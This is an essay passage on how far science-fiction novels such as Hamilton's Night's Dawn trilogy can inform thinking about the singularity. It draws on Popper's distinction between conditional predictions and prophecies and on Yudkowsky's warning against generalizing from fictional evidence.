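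Stories can still test whether ideas fit together. For five centuries, Hamilton's Edenists link their minds and preserve them after death without a runaway, although some people assume that either practice would lead straight to a singularity. The story doesn't contradict itself, because nothing in Edenist society uses each gain in intelligence to produce a larger one. A story can also reveal a gap. When Bear has cells as clever as flatworms redesign themselves, a reader can ask who chose the better designs. But this test is fairly weak, because a novelist can skip a difficult step and an exciting plot makes the omission hard to notice.

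Karl Popper distinguished technological predictions, which concern what would follow if people took certain steps, from prophecies, which announce what will happen whatever people do. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two. A novel is most useful as a conditional prediction. Hamilton can suggest what might follow if people had affinity, but we can't infer from this whether they ever will.

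Yudkowsky gave a blunter warning in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that people discuss AI by citing films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as though they were past cases to learn from, even though writers made up the events in them. Even people who know this may base the possibilities they consider on a film, and so neglect futures that no film has shown.

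The Night's Dawn trilogy runs to about three thousand pages, and that much detail makes the mistake more tempting. A richly described future feels more probable, although every added detail is one more thing that could be wrong. If a story depends on ten independent assumptions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 11 per cent.
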